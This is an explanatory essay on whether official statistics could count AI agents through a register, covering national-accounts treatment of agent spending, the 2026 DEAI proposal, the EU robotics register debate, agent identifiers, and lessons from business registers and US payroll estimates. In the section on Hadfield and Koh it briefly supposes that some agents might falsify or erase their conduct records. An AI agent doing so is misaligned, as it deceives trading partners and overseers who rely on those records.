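# Registers of AI agents for economic statistics: proposals, precedents and limits

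## How does the work of AI agents enter official statistics now?

A register of AI agents would be an official list of the software agents that do paid work in an economy, which statistical offices would use to count the agents and measure what they produce. No statistical office keeps such a list today. In 2026 three Ukrainian economists, Reznikova, Panchenko and Grod, proposed a register that would give an identifier to every agent above a certain level of productivity and require reports on its output and energy use. Whether such a register would add anything depends on what official statistics already record. The money that firms pay for an agent's work already enters the national accounts, but under headings such as software or computer services, which also cover many other things.

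An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Suppose an insurer sets one up to handle claims, using a model from an outside company. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The agent it has set up counts as one deployment, however many copies run. Each running copy is an instance, and the number of instances may rise from three on a Sunday night to four hundred on Monday morning.

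### Where an agent's cost lands in the accounts

A statistical office learns about an economy in stages. It keeps a business register, which is a list of firms with an identifier for each, and draws its survey samples from that list. The surveys, together with tax records, supply figures on firms' sales, purchases, wages and investment. From these, national accountants work out each industry's value added:

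value added = gross output − intermediate inputs

Intermediate inputs are the goods and services that a producer uses up in making its own. A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of the value added by all its producers. Accountants can reach the same total by adding up final spending (consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports) or the incomes that production generates, chiefly wages and profits.

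In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Economy*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, use three small cases to show how AI software enters GDP. In one, a telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for a customer service application that includes AI. Accountants record the whole $100 as investment in software, and GDP rises by $100. In another, the company builds the application itself, with $50 of research and $50 of programming. Accountants record both sums as investment and the matching $100 of income as the company's own operating surplus, which is roughly its profit before depreciation.

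The remaining case is the closest to renting an agent. A software developer pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input, so the developer's value added is $75 and the AI provider's is $25. Highfill and colleagues warn against treating the $25 as the contribution of AI. If the tool saved the developer time, the gain is included in the developer's operating surplus, where it is "not separately identifiable".

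Whether spending on AI counts as investment or as an intermediate input depends mostly on the contract. The rule comes from the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international manual for compiling these figures. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts for the manual's latest revision, applies the rule to AI. A licence is an asset if the user expects to work with the software for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. Regular payments without a long-term contract count as buying a service. AI inside a machine is not recorded separately, so a farmer's purchase of an autonomous tractor is recorded as the purchase of a tractor.

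When the provider is abroad, the payment is also an import. Cloud companies move work between servers and sites, so it can be hard to know where a computation ran. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the new edition of the SNA, therefore relies on spending flows, which are easier to trace.

### A firm with $10m of output

An imaginary firm sells $10m of services a year. It spends $4m on bought-in goods and services and $4.5m on wages for 60 people, which leaves a profit of $1.5m. It then replaces 20 of those people, whose wages total $1.5m, with an agent service that costs $1m a year, and keeps selling the same services at the same prices. The last column of the table shows a variant in which the firm pays $3m once for a three-year licence.

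| $m a year | Before | Agent service, paid monthly | Agent software, three-year licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Intermediate inputs | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Value added | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Wages | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Profit before depreciation | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

With the monthly service, the firm's value added falls by $1m although it sells exactly as much as before, and its profit rises by $0.5m. Value added per employee goes from $100,000 to $125,000. What happens to GDP depends on the provider. A domestic provider has $1m of new sales, and that sum becomes value added either in its own accounts or in those of its domestic suppliers of electricity and computing, so GDP stays where it was. If the provider is foreign, imports rise by $1m and GDP falls by $1m, with the same services reaching the same customers. (All this leaves out whatever the 20 people go on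 to do. If they find other work in the country, they add to GDP there.)

Two firms can use identical agents at the same total price and appear quite differently in the statistics if one buys a licence and the other pays monthly. The licence buyer's value added stays at $6m, and its profit looks $1m higher than under the monthly contract until one deducts $1m a year for the licence's depreciation. In the year of purchase, a domestic provider's $3m sale counts as investment and raises GDP by that amount.

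The entries in the table do not depend on how many agents did the work. They would be the same for one deployment with a single instance as for forty deployments with thousands. The people who left also appear in labour statistics, which count jobs and hours as well as wages, but the only record of the agents that replaced them is the amount billed.

### What the 2025 System of National Accounts changed

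The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) is the first edition to address AI by name, though the 2008 edition's rules for software and research covered it in practice. The draft chapter of the 2025 edition places AI in a class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to report AI as an "of which" item, a sub-line within the software total.

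The Inter-secretariat Working Group limited its definition of AI to software partly for convenience. It reasoned that AI basically consists of programs and that, although there was a case for including hardware, a software-only definition would be more practical. The group also found that AI didn't fit perfectly in the same asset family as software. The manual defines that family as knowledge resulting from research or development, whereas an AI system applies knowledge and carries out tasks with some autonomy, so the group proposed widening that definition.

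The new edition also counts data as an asset if its owner uses it in production for more than a year. Firms produce most of their data themselves, so accountants value it at what it cost to produce. Under the draft chapter, accountants record training data separately from the AI software trained on it, unless a firm assembled the data for one program and cannot reuse it. They record no investment when a program improves through use, because the cost of that learning is probably small, but they may assume a longer working life for the software.

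These changes concern assets, so they give limited information about agents. The imaginary firm pays $1m a year for its monthly service but acquires no asset, so that spending would not enter the new AI line. The provider's own software would enter that line in the accounts of the provider's country. To track the service, accountants would need finer product categories for cloud computing and related services, which the draft chapter suggests adding to existing classifications.

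Countries are also slow to adopt new editions of the national accounts manual. British GDP still follows the 2008 edition, as the Office for National Statistics (ONS) explains in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, which it last revised in September 2026. In the United States, Highfill and Samuels (2026) reported in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that no line of the national accounts identified AI's economic impact. The American tables of what each industry makes and buys have thousands of product categories, including three for different powered circular saw blades, but none for AI alone. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) expected that new government data collections to fill this gap would take many years.

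Both offices are working on separate accounts in the meantime. The ONS plans a thematic account, which regroups AI-related products from across the national accounts. BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of 2026. They are meant to cover the production of AI, including data centres, algorithm development and energy use, so they would provide much more information about the industry that supplies agents than about businesses that use them, such as insurers.

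### Unpriced benefits, unattributed output, uncounted agents

People who complain that official statistics miss AI often conflate three problems. Some benefits of AI have no price, so GDP excludes them however good the data are. Other gains are included in GDP, but nobody can tell how much of them to credit to AI. The third problem is that nobody counts the agents. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

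Free use is the clearest case of a benefit without a price, and national accounts record nothing for it as household consumption. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures for May 2025 of about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, which means fewer than one user in twenty was paying. Economists have proposed valuing such services by the cost of providing them, by the price of the paid version, or through experiments that ask people how much money they would accept to go without them.

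Improvements at an unchanged price are similarly hard to measure. *Counting AI*, a Brookings article on how to bring AI into American statistics, gives the example of a model whose useful service doubles through better tuning while its recorded cost stays flat. Price indices should show a fall in the price per unit of service, and real output should rise. In practice, software price indices are often too coarse or too slow to capture the change.

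Recorded output can fall while people become better off. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of medical triage by chatbot, where patients might get equal or better results from fewer paid transactions. This is not an error in the accounts, because GDP measures production rather than welfare, and a list of agents would not change it. Brookings adds that some costs also go unpriced, including new openings for cyberattack and the loss of value to writers and artists whose work trained the models. The net size of what is missing is therefore uncertain.

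Business surveys contribute to the attribution problem. Coyle and Poquiz found that they tend to lump purchases of AI services together with other software services. Surveys of AI use typically ask whether a firm has adopted AI, not what kind it bought or how much it spent. Even perfect spending figures would leave out changes in how firms work. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to the arrival of steam power, when a table of inputs and outputs would have shown more steam engines and more cotton but not the development of the factory. When an airline uses AI to plan better routes and burns less fuel, the gain ends up in total factor productivity, which is the growth left over after statisticians have accounted for labour and capital and does not identify its causes.

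According to a Brookings article, part of the same problem arises because accountants treat some investment as running costs. Firms that adopt AI build models, curate data, write libraries of prompts and reorganise their work. The article says they must book most of this as current expense, so measured productivity dips at first and jumps later, and the later gain is attributed to the residual or not attributed at all. This claim seems too broad. BEA already counts in-house AI research and software as investment, as its telecommunications case shows, and the 2025 SNA adds long-lived data. The argument is stronger for retraining staff and redesigning workflows, which stay outside the asset boundary.

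Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, point out that AI activity is spread over dozens of industry categories and that most AI output, being an intermediate good, nets out of GDP. Netting out prevents double counting and does not leave the output uncounted. The imaginary firm's $1m agent service is in GDP once, inside the price of what the firm sells. Korinek and McKelvey are concerned about a future in which AI substitutes for labour on a large scale, and do not claim that mismeasurement of AI is yet large enough to change headline figures materially. That fits the finding of Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effects on American productivity growth still appear small and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

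Brookings proposes an AI Intensity Index, for which AI companies would report how much text and other output their models process, in a common unit, by industry and region. The index would measure the volume of use quickly and without burdening firms. It would not count agents, because one agent that runs all day could produce the same figure as a thousand employees who each ask a question.

Coyle and Poquiz list the "agentic workforce" among the new problems of measurement and name AI-specific business registers as one possible source of data on it. Brookings suggests that existing registers of firms could tag businesses that focus on AI. In either case, each entry would presumably be a firm. A register might list or tag an insurer, for example, but it would still not show whether the insurer ran one claims agent or fifty.

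## What would a register of AI agents contain?

*Digital Agents as Functional Equivalents of Economic Actors* (Reznikova, Panchenko and Grod, 2026) proposes a register called digital economic agent identification, or DEAI. Each agent above a productivity threshold would have an identifier, much like the code that a state gives a company. The register would contain regular reports on each agent's output and energy use. It would also record when each agent was created and terminated, so that officials could track the number of agents over time.

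The three economists would measure productivity in cognitive full-time equivalents (cFTE), where one cFTE is the work a skilled person does in a year of about 2,000 hours. They would measure energy as the electricity used per cFTE. Suppose an insurer's claims agent does the work of 40 claims handlers. Its entry would contain an identifier, its productivity of 40 cFTE, its electricity use per cFTE, a start date and, once the insurer switched the agent off, an end date.

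The proposal mentions no field for the insurer's name, industry or country. A statistical office would need all three to compare the 40 cFTE with the insurer's sales and wage bill, and without them the register could produce only totals. Perhaps Reznikova and colleagues take these fields for granted, since somebody has to file the reports. They compare the scheme to the registration of vehicles or industrial equipment, and they do not intend it to make an agent a legal person.

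### "Shadow demography"

The register is a small part of an argument about population. Economists have long treated the supply of workers as a limit on a country's output, which is why forecasters expected ageing to slow China and the European Union and young populations to help India and Africa. Reznikova and colleagues argue that agents weaken this link, because a country short of workers can add agents instead. Population figures would then predict a country's economic prospects less well, and statisticians would also want to know the number of agents.

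The economists call the agents that nobody counts "shadow demography", after the shadow economy, which is economic activity that official statistics do not record although it affects the wider economy. They say that firms deploy, scale up and shut down agents without any formal procedure, and that tax authorities do not treat agents as units of employment. Registration would turn shadow demography into "algorithmic demography", a population that statisticians could measure and compare between countries. The economists expect agents to be treated as the shadow economy was in the twentieth century, when it was first neglected, then roughly estimated, and finally included regularly in macroeconomic statistics.

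The analogy with the shadow economy works for the number of agents but much less well for what they produce. A builder who takes cash and declares nothing hides output from the national accounts, but when an insurer pays for a claims agent, the accounts already include both the payment and the output. National accountants brought the shadow economy into GDP largely by estimation, for instance by comparing the work that households report in surveys with the work that firms declare, and they never had a list of undeclared workers. If agents did follow that path, statisticians would end up with estimates of agents' work and might never have a register.

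Reznikova and colleagues think agents could enter the statistics much faster than the shadow economy did, because agents are digital and therefore leave a computational footprint. They don't elaborate, but they may mean that agents leave far more traces than, say, undeclared building work. Each time the claims agent calls its model, the model's provider can record the call to bill for it, the cloud company can meter the computing, and the insurer's own systems can log the claim.

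AI agents leave digital records, but different companies hold different parts of them, and some are kept only briefly. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, found that companies offering language models were increasingly promising business customers not to log inputs or outputs. Under Google's version, logs lasted 72 hours. Billing records would presumably last longer, but they would not show how many claims an insurer's agent had settled. To fill in a register entry, somebody would have to join the provider's records to the insurer's. Nobody has written a rule setting out what to report. Once there is one, digital records would probably make reporting cheaper.

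### A concept without a pilot

Reznikova and colleagues describe their method as theoretical and analytical. They mark the data availability statement "not applicable" and report no pilot, survey or trial register. The article appeared in March 2026 in *Actual Problems of International Relations*, a journal that Reznikova edits. According to the article's disclosure statement, other editors handled the manuscript, which underwent independent peer review. Most of the article concerns growth, pensions, taxation and inequality between countries. It discusses DEAI in one main paragraph and briefly again near the end.

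To argue that the system is feasible, the economists cite other researchers' proposals to license agents before they work in sensitive fields such as finance and law. This is weak evidence because, although it shows that other people also want oversight of agents, nobody has tried those schemes either.

The article omits some details that determine what the register would measure, although it would be unfair to fault a conceptual article for lacking a reporting form.

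### What the proposal leaves open

Reznikova and colleagues give no value for the threshold and do not define what counts as one agent. They acknowledge that this is difficult because a single program may do the work of dozens of people, while thousands of tiny agents may combine on a single task. Suppose a government sets the threshold at 10 cFTE. An insurer whose claims agent does the work of 40 people must register it. A rival has five separate agents, for motor, home, travel, health and pet claims, each doing the work of eight people. It does not have to register any of them, although their total is also 40 cFTE. A firm that wanted to avoid reporting could divide its work among agents in the same way.

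The economists also suggest that, in the longer term, governments might require firms to separate software complexes into identifiable units by function, much as competition authorities can break up a company. This would help with sprawling systems in which nobody can tell where one agent stops and the next begins. But it could make the threshold problem worse, because each unit would be smaller than the whole and all of them might fall below the threshold unless the rule added them together. It is unclear whether a firm would have to rebuild its software or only report on it in parts. Reporting in parts would be much cheaper, and statistical offices already ask many large companies for separate figures on each site.

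The proposal does not specify who would file the reports. The insurer knows how many claims its agent settled, but it probably does not know how much electricity that took, because it rents the model. The model's provider or its cloud company may know the electricity use but not the number of claims. Whichever company had to file would need figures from another.

The reports would be "periodic", which could mean monthly or yearly. The interval matters most for short-lived agents. If every running copy counted as an agent, the insurer that goes from three copies to four hundred overnight would have to record 397 new agents. A yearly report on the agents running at the time would miss nearly all of them.

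Reznikova and colleagues want the register to serve both statistical and regulatory accounting, but they don't say who would run it or how reports would be checked. Combining the two purposes could make the reports less accurate. Statistical offices usually promise firms that their answers will be used only for statistics, which gives firms less reason to misreport. Reznikova and colleagues would also use the register to charge contributions on agents that replace workers, so each reported cFTE could cost a firm money. With a threshold of 10 cFTE, an insurer whose agent does more work than that might report nine to stay below it.

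The most serious gap, given the article's interest in comparing countries, is that DEAI has no rule on which country would register an agent that operates across borders. An insurer in Kyiv, for example, might rent an American company's model that runs on servers in Ireland. The economists cite projections that the United States and China will account for most of the growth in data centres' electricity use up to 2030. If the register counted agents where their servers were, those two countries would have very large agent populations, whoever was using them. If it counted agents where their deployers were, Ukraine's population would include every agent that its firms rented from abroad. The ranking of countries could depend more on this choice than on what the agents did.

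### Europe's plan to count robots

Ten years before DEAI, European legislators considered asking firms for similar figures about robots. The European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) was a draft report from its Committee on Legal Affairs, with Mady Delvaux as rapporteur, the member in charge of the text. Under its annex, companies would have had to disclose:

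- the number of "smart robots" they used;
- their savings in social security contributions from using robotics in place of people;
- an evaluation of how much of their revenue, in amount and proportion, came from robotics and AI.

The main text was more tentative than the annex. In it, the committee asked only for consideration of a "possible need" for company reporting, for the purposes of taxation and social security contributions. It was concerned that systems financed from wages might run short of money if robots took over a large part of people's work.

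Firms would have struggled to compile some of these figures. A company that replaced 20 people with total annual wages of $1.5m could calculate that, at a contribution rate of 20 per cent, it saved $300,000 a year. A new company that used robots from the start would have replaced nobody, so it might report no saving even if it made the same goods with the same machines. The share of revenue would be harder still to calculate, because revenue usually depends on both people and robots. The draft also defined a smart robot as having a physical support, so a firm that relied on software agents could have reported zero robots while attributing most of its revenue to AI.

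In the draft, the committee proposed that a new European agency run an EU-wide register of advanced robots "for the purposes of traceability". The company disclosures, which come closest to DEAI's reports on output, were not part of that register.

The disclosure duty did not survive the committee stage. It is absent from the annex to the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the version that the committee sent to the full Parliament in January 2017. (A call for a debate on new employment models, including a basic income, did get that far but is missing from the final resolution.)

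The European Parliament adopted that resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017. The adopted text kept the register but limited it to cases "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots". Parliament also asked the European Commission to study several options, including a registration number linking each robot to a compensation fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could find out who had contributed and the limits of liability. It also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" with data on every transaction and the logic behind the robot's decisions. These measures would have helped to establish what a robot had done and who should pay for damage, but they would not have measured what the robot produced.

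Members replaced the company reports with a request that the Commission monitor which jobs appeared and disappeared as robot use grew, and study what might happen to social security. The resulting figures would have described workers rather than robots. The definition of a smart robot still required "at least a minor physical support", which excludes agents that are only software. According to the National Law Review, the Commission replied in May 2017 with initiatives on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding.

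### Identifiers that travel with the agent

Chan and colleagues want information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, so that regulators can investigate fraud, malfunctions and other harm. One measure they propose is an agent identifier, which accompanies the agent's actions. When a claims agent asks a bank to pay a customer, for example, the request could carry a short header showing that it came from an agent. A more specific identifier would point to that particular agent and could come with an "agent card", which might describe the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, the sector it works in, and the people and companies behind it. The card would supply some of the fields that DEAI lacks.

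Statistics come up only briefly, when Chan and colleagues suggest that summary statistics based on identifiers could inform governments and the public about how much agents operate in high-risk settings. A bank regulator might learn, for example, that agents sent 8 per cent of payment requests in March. That figure would be based on a count of actions. To count the agents themselves, the regulator would need identifiers unique to each one, and it would still miss any agent that never made a payment.

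The scheme would also focus on different agents than DEAI's would, because Chan and colleagues think the amount of information collected should rise with the risk of the activity. It might collect detailed information about a small trading agent but little about one that reconciles invoices for a whole supermarket chain, so the resulting statistics could be good for finance but poor for office work.

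Two of their suggestions might still help DEAI. One is that regulation could cover businesses above a certain size. Authorities can usually look up a firm's size, but they would have to work out an agent's productivity before knowing whether it belonged on the register. The other comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises American futures markets. It collects identifying details of traders above a threshold so it can combine data from their different accounts and brokers. A similar rule for agents would catch the insurer with five agents of 8 cFTE each.

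Chan and colleagues are also more cautious about feasibility. Agents can start other agents, and in 2024 there was no method for determining when one had done so, so any record of agents' creation would have gaps. They warn that information about people's agents may amount to information about the people, and propose that officials get only the detail they need, which for some purposes would mean only aggregated figures. They call for further research and do not advocate adopting their measures immediately.

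### Registration as a condition of trade

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats registration as part of what makes markets work. People who don't know each other trade more readily if each can identify the other and take a dispute to court. States have made this possible, often while pursuing other aims. The Qin imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BCE to help with taxation, forced labour and conscription. In Athens, a man needed citizenship to own land or enforce a contract in court, and he became a citizen by registering in his father's village unit. Firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts.

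AI agents have nothing comparable. As one remedy, Hadfield and Koh consider a register that links every agent that enters into contracts or transactions to a person or organisation responsible for all its actions. This is difficult when an agent does something nobody could have foreseen, because few legal systems hold people liable for that. The alternative is to let agents sue and be sued in their own names, as companies can.

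In the first of these versions, the most important field in the register would be the name of the responsible party, while output and electricity would not matter. The register might also include a record of the agent's conduct, and Hadfield and Koh ask how much of that record should be permanent. With a permanent record, future trading partners could see that an agent had broken a contract. But it might also send too much business to the few agents with long and favourable histories, and some agents might be able to falsify or erase their records. A statistical office would want to keep old entries so that it could count how many agents had stopped working in a given year. It could keep them for its own use even if trading partners no longer saw them.

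### Which agents would each proposal record?

The proposals would produce quite different lists. The table applies them to three cases: the claims agent that does the work of 40 people, an agent that buys groceries for one household, and a robot that moves pallets in a warehouse.

| Proposal | Main purpose | Claims agent | Household shopping agent | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2016 company disclosures | Tax and social security | Only within the share of revenue | No | Yes, if it counts as "smart" |
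| European Parliament, 2017 register | Traceability and liability | No | No | If the register covers its category |
| Chan and colleagues | Accountability for harm | Yes, in more detail if the work is high-risk | Probably, when it buys something | Possibly |
| Hadfield and Koh | Contracts, liability and reputation | If it enters into transactions | Yes | Unlikely |
| Reznikova and colleagues | Statistics and regulation | If the threshold is below 40 cFTE | Not unless the threshold is very low | Unclear, as cFTE measures cognitive work |

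Only Reznikova and colleagues set out to measure a population of agents, and they also want the figures for regulation. The 2016 disclosures would have given statisticians useful numbers as a by-product of tax policy.

A register built for accountability could still be useful for statistics. Statistical offices routinely use tax and company records that other authorities collect for their own purposes, but to use them well, they need to know what the records leave out. A register of agents that enter into contracts, for example, would omit agents that only handle a firm's internal paperwork, and such paperwork may be much of the work that agents do.

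## What do registers of firms and vehicles show, and what do they miss?

Reznikova and colleagues compare DEAI, their proposed register of agents, to the registers of companies and vehicles. Governments have kept both kinds of register for decades, so there is plenty of evidence about what they can do. Officials can usually tell how many firms or vehicles there are and whom to ask about each one. They are much slower to find out that a firm or vehicle is gone, and they need other data to learn what any of them produce.

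### From companies to enterprises

A statistical office builds its business register mostly from records that other authorities keep for their own purposes. The company registry has names, addresses and directors. The tax authority has sales and profits, and the payroll or social insurance office has numbers of employees and their wages. UNECE (2007), the United Nations' regional commission for Europe, set conditions for combining these records into one list. The office must be free to use every relevant source, in practice as well as in law, and must update the list frequently. It must also be able to follow the same unit over time and keep a history of events such as mergers.

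The office begins by matching the records. If all the authorities use the same number for a firm, software can join their files on that number. Otherwise, somebody has to decide whether "Dnipro Freight Ltd" in one file is the same firm as "Dnipro Freight Services" in another. Many countries still have no unique business identifier, according to the Global Initiative on Unique Identifiers for Businesses' *Questionnaire on the Use of Unique Identifiers* (2025), which makes it harder for them to link tax, company and employer records. An identifier for agents would have the same weakness, because it could connect an insurer's claims agent to its electricity use only if the cloud company stored the agent's number with its meter readings.

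The office then has to turn legal units into statistical units. A legal unit is a company or person that can legally trade, and a statistical unit is what the office wants to count. An insurer might consist of three companies: one holds the licence and collects the premiums, another employs all 600 staff, and a third owns the offices. If the office counted them separately, the first would have sales but no staff, and the second would have 600 staff but no customers. The office therefore treats the three as one enterprise. EU law defines an enterprise, roughly, as the smallest combination of legal units that produces something and has some autonomy in its decisions.

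These choices are hard enough that manuals cover them at length. Eurostat's *Business Registers Recommendations Manual* (2010) has a separate section on enterprises with several legal units. When experts drafted the United Nations' *UN Guidelines on SBR*, the global manual on statistical business registers, they listed the choice of units and the role of multinational companies among the issues they wanted to update. A register of agents would need a comparable rule for what counts as one agent.

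The office can use the finished register to count enterprises by industry, size and region. The register is also a sampling frame, the list from which the office draws a survey sample. To measure insurers' sales, for example, an office might pick 200 of the 1,500 insurers on its list, send them a questionnaire, and scale up the answers. According to UNECE's *Guidelines on Business Registers*, supplying such frames was the register's traditional function, and the register has since also become crucial for combining administrative data.

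### Who gets onto the list

Every business register has an entry threshold, often only because a tax has one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) builds its list of employers from firms' accounts with state unemployment insurance systems. Under the general federal test, an employer is liable for unemployment tax once it pays $1,500 in wages in a quarter or has at least one employee in 20 different weeks of a year. Some states set lower thresholds. Employers with an account must report their employment and wages every quarter.

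These records cover about 97 per cent of the jobs that the national payroll survey is meant to measure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). BLS estimates the remaining 3 per cent from other sources, such as the railways' pension board. The list misses most American businesses, because they have no employees and therefore no account.

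This is encouraging for DEAI, which would also have a threshold. A register could miss most agents and still capture most of their work if that work is as concentrated among large agents as employment is among large employers, but nobody knows whether it is.

Registers of firms are harder to build in countries with large informal sectors, because many firms there appear in no administrative record. The United Nations guidelines are meant to cover such countries, where statistical offices use business surveys to make up for scarce administrative data. Statisticians may have to walk through a market and list the stalls, and there is no obvious way to do the same for agents.

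### When a new company is not a new firm

A company registry gains an entry whenever someone files the paperwork, but statisticians define births more narrowly. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, defines the birth of an enterprise as the creation of a new combination of production factors, such as people, premises and equipment, and a death as the dissolution of such a combination. In both cases no other enterprise can be involved, so firms that open or close solely because of a restructuring, merger or break-up do not count.

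If the owners of two courier firms, one with 100 employees and one with 50, close both companies and move everyone into a new one, the company registry shows two closures and one opening. The business statistics show no births or deaths, because the same 150 people are delivering the same parcels. If the larger firm buys the smaller one instead, it keeps its identification number and the smaller one ceases to exist, according to the *Eurostat − OECD Manual on Business Demography Statistics*. The manual adds that the buyer, which has gone from 100 employees to 150, could then be mistaken for a high-growth enterprise.

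To apply these definitions, an office has to recognise an old firm under a new number. European offices usually compare who controls the firm, what it does and where it is, and treat it as the same enterprise if most of these have stayed the same. Offices would need such a test far more often for agents than for firms. An insurer might replace the model behind its claims agent twice a year, and if each replacement got a new number, the register would record a death and a birth each time, even though the claims process had not changed.

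Where identification numbers persist, a register is useful for following firms over time. Eurostat tracks new enterprises for five years to see how many survive and how they grow. A statistical office can produce such figures from the register alone or combine it with other sources, and the United Nations recommends using the register partly because it can reduce costs. DEAI's record of when each agent started and stopped is therefore one of the more promising parts of the proposal, as long as someone reports when agents stop.

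### Firms that have closed but stay on the list

Owners have good reason to register a firm, since they need its number to open a bank account, hire staff or reclaim tax. They gain much less by reporting that it has closed. The owner of a failed café may stop filing, and for some months officials cannot tell the closed café from one that is late with its forms. Other companies stay on the register for years with no staff or sales, perhaps because the owner wants to keep the name.

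Closed firms that remain on a register distort surveys. A list of 1,000 firms might include 100 that have closed. If the other 900 sell $1m each, total sales are $900m. The statistical office picks 100 firms at random and gets 90 replies, with average sales of $1m. If it assumes that the ten firms that didn't reply are still trading, it will multiply $1m by 1,000 and report $1bn, which is 11 per cent too much. If it assumes that they have all closed, it will undercount sales whenever some of them are still trading.

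This problem cannot be fully solved. Decker (2026) points out in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that every business survey faces it. Waiting helps, because a firm that has reported no wages or sales for two years has very probably closed. Under European statistical rules, a firm that restarts within two years has not died, so final figures on deaths arrive at least two years late.

### How the United States estimates openings and closures

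The American payroll survey is the best-documented attempt to account for business openings and closures in close to real time. Its sample covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, with roughly 622,000 worksites and about a quarter of all non-farm employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Net Birth-Death Model*. BLS draws the sample from unemployment insurance accounts, where new firms take a while to appear. Decker notes that a new firm cannot enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee.

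BLS fills the gap in two steps, which come to this:

jobs this month = jobs last month × (1 + growth rate of continuing firms) + forecast for remaining openings and closures

BLS calculates the growth rate from firms that replied in both months. It then applies that rate to every firm, treating those that have stopped replying as though they were still open. The estimate therefore still includes the jobs lost in closures, which stand in for the jobs in new firms that the survey cannot reach. This works fairly well because openings and closures have tended to rise and fall together. The forecast covers any remaining difference.

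In a hypothetical industry with 100,000 jobs, firms with 2,000 jobs close during the month, the rest grow by 1 per cent, and new firms create 2,300 jobs. The true total is 98,980 + 2,300 = 101,280. The survey step gives 101,000, so the forecast must add 280. If a downturn cuts the jobs in new firms to 1,500 but the forecast remains 280, BLS will publish 101,280 when the true total is 100,480.

The forecast can go wrong in this way because it relies on old data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) fits a time-series model to about five years of full counts from the insurance records, which come out six to nine months after the month they describe. In its *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions*, BLS acknowledges persistent and relatively large forecast errors since 2020. Since the January 2026 figures, it has also fed the survey's current growth rate into the model every month.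 Decker finds that this has reduced errors in the past but warns that it might exaggerate random movements in the survey.

The model has a large effect on the published figures. In October 2026 it contributed 412,000 jobs to a preliminary increase of 1,023,000, before seasonal adjustment. Decker calculates that the model's forecasts accounted for more than 70 per cent of the private job gains that BLS had published for the year to March 2025.

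Each year BLS replaces its estimate for March with the nearly complete count from the insurance records. The difference, called the benchmark revision, roughly measures the total error built up over the year. The table uses the 2025 article for 2021 to 2024, BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) for 2025, and its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) for the latest figure, which BLS will finalise in February 2027.

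| March of | Revision to number of jobs | Per cent of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −7,000 | Less than 0.05 |
| 2022 | +506,000 | +0.3 |
| 2023 | −187,000 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | −598,000 | −0.4 |
| 2025 | −862,000 | −0.5 |
| 2026 (preliminary) | −79,000 | −0.1 |

Half a per cent is a small error in the number of jobs, but it can be a very large error in the change in that number. Reuters (2026) reported that after the benchmark in February 2026, estimated employment growth for 2025 was revised from 584,000 to 181,000. Errors of this kind would matter for an agent register, because its users would mostly want to know how fast agents are spreading.

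Decker attributes only 14 per cent of the 2025 revision to the birth-death model. This somewhat understates the model's contribution, because Decker compares the outcome with forecasts that BLS had already updated once, improving them by more than 200,000 jobs. The rest of the revision came mostly from the survey. Firms that didn't reply may have grown more slowly than those that did, and some firms reported different numbers to the survey and to their state. Even an excellent sampling frame could not prevent either problem.

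The register has errors of its own. In the 2018 benchmark, BLS moved about 336,000 jobs out of the category for wholesale agents and brokers after a recoding exercise. A year later it removed 16,000 railway jobs that it had counted twice, and corrected the series back to 1990. Mistakes like these barely affect the national total but can badly distort the figures for one industry.

BLS's methods would work poorly for agents. A lag of six to nine months is tolerable when most firms last for years, but an insurer might run an extra agent for one storm season and shut it down before the first count came out. There are no past counts of agents to forecast from. Estimating openings from closures would also be risky while adoption is growing quickly, because openings would probably far outnumber closures.

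The American employer records cover jobs and wages but not output. Sales figures come from separate surveys and arrive much later. Decker reports that by February 2026, BLS had aligned the payroll figures with a near-complete count for March 2025, while two surveys that feed into GDP, one of retailers' sales and one of manufacturers' shipments, had incorporated annual data only up to 2022.

### What a vehicle register records

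Vehicles are easier to count than firms. The manufacturer marks each vehicle with an identification number, normally 17 characters long, which stays with the vehicle for life. The registration authority adds a number plate and records a keeper, who answers for taxes and fines and may not be the owner if the vehicle is leased. Officials can use these entries to count the total stock of vehicles and the new ones each month, and they know whom to contact about each. Coverage is not quite complete, because some EU countries do not require mopeds or light quadricycles to be registered, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1738* (2026), a new law on vehicle design and scrapping.

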